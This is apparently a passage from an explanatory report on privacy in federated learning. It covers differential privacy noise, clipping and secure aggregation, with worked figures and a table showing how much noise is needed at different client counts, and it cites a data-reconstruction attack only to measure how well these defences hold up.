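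Each server in *PVBRF-ID* also learns which updates the filter rejected. These rejections revealed almost nothing about how unusual a site's data were, but the filter rejected fewer than 1% of honest updates, so the servers had few rejections to learn from.

### Adding noise to the total

None of these checks limits what an honestly computed total reveals, which is the purpose of differential privacy. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues give the usual definition. A method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets x and y that differ in one record and any set of results S,

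P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(y) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε is the privacy limit introduced earlier, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. When the aim is to protect a client's whole contribution instead of one record, x and y differ in all the data that client holds.

The amount of noise depends on how much one client can change the total. Clients therefore shorten any update longer than a set length C, a step called clipping. For ε up to 1, a standard formula gives the standard deviation of the noise on each entry of the sum:

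σ = C · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 4.8C.

If the clients do not trust anyone with their updates and have no secure aggregation, each has to add this much noise to its own update. With 100 clients, the noise on the sum is 48C, because the sum of independent noise grows with the square root of the number of clients. Mansouri and colleagues describe this build-up as the main concern with using differential privacy alone.

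With secure aggregation, nobody sees any individual update, so only the sum needs the full amount of noise. Each of the 100 clients can add a tenth of that amount, 0.48C, and the sum still has the full 4.8C. According to Mehmood and colleagues, this combination, called distributed differential privacy, provably prevents anyone from reconstructing a person's data from the messages. Most protocols work on whole numbers, so the noise must be whole numbers too. Peter Kairouz, Ziyu Liu and Thomas Steinke showed in 2021 that such noise, with fewer than 16 bits per value, gives nearly the same accuracy as noise added by a trusted server.

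When clients drop out, the noise they would have added is lost, and clients that collude with the server can subtract theirs. If up to a third of the clients might do either, each has to add about 22% more noise. Repeated rounds also weaken the privacy guarantee. By the simplest rule the ε values add up, so 100 rounds with ε = 1 give a total of 100. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but long training still needs more noise in each round than a single round would.

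The resulting loss of accuracy depends mainly on the number of clients. For one round and a model with a million parameters, the table uses the formula above to compare the length of the noise in the average with C, the maximum length of the average update.

| Clients in the round | Length of the noise |
|---|---|
| 10 | 484 × C |
| 100 | 48 × C |
| 10,000 | 0.48 × C |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 × C |

Training can tolerate some noise because the noise partly averages out over many rounds, but ten hospitals could not train a useful model of this size with enough noise to hide each hospital's whole contribution. They could instead protect individual patients, which takes much less noise because one patient usually changes a hospital's update only slightly.

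In the tests by Huang and colleagues described earlier, even a little noise harmed training. Those tests did not use secure aggregation to split the noise among clients, so they do not show how much the combination would harm training.

In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, every tested level of noise reduced the number of fully recovered sentences from 100 to zero. Clipping without noise did not reduce the number.

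Some designers use secure aggregation without the noise that differential privacy adds. *FPLIER* (2026), a federated method for analysing gene activity, describes the two as complementary, but uses only secure aggregation and looks for settings that appear safe in tests. Such tests can quickly go out of date as attacks improve. In the 2026 experiments, three earlier attacks on text, including DAGER and SOMP, recovered no complete sentences from the averages, while the new attack recovered up to 80%.
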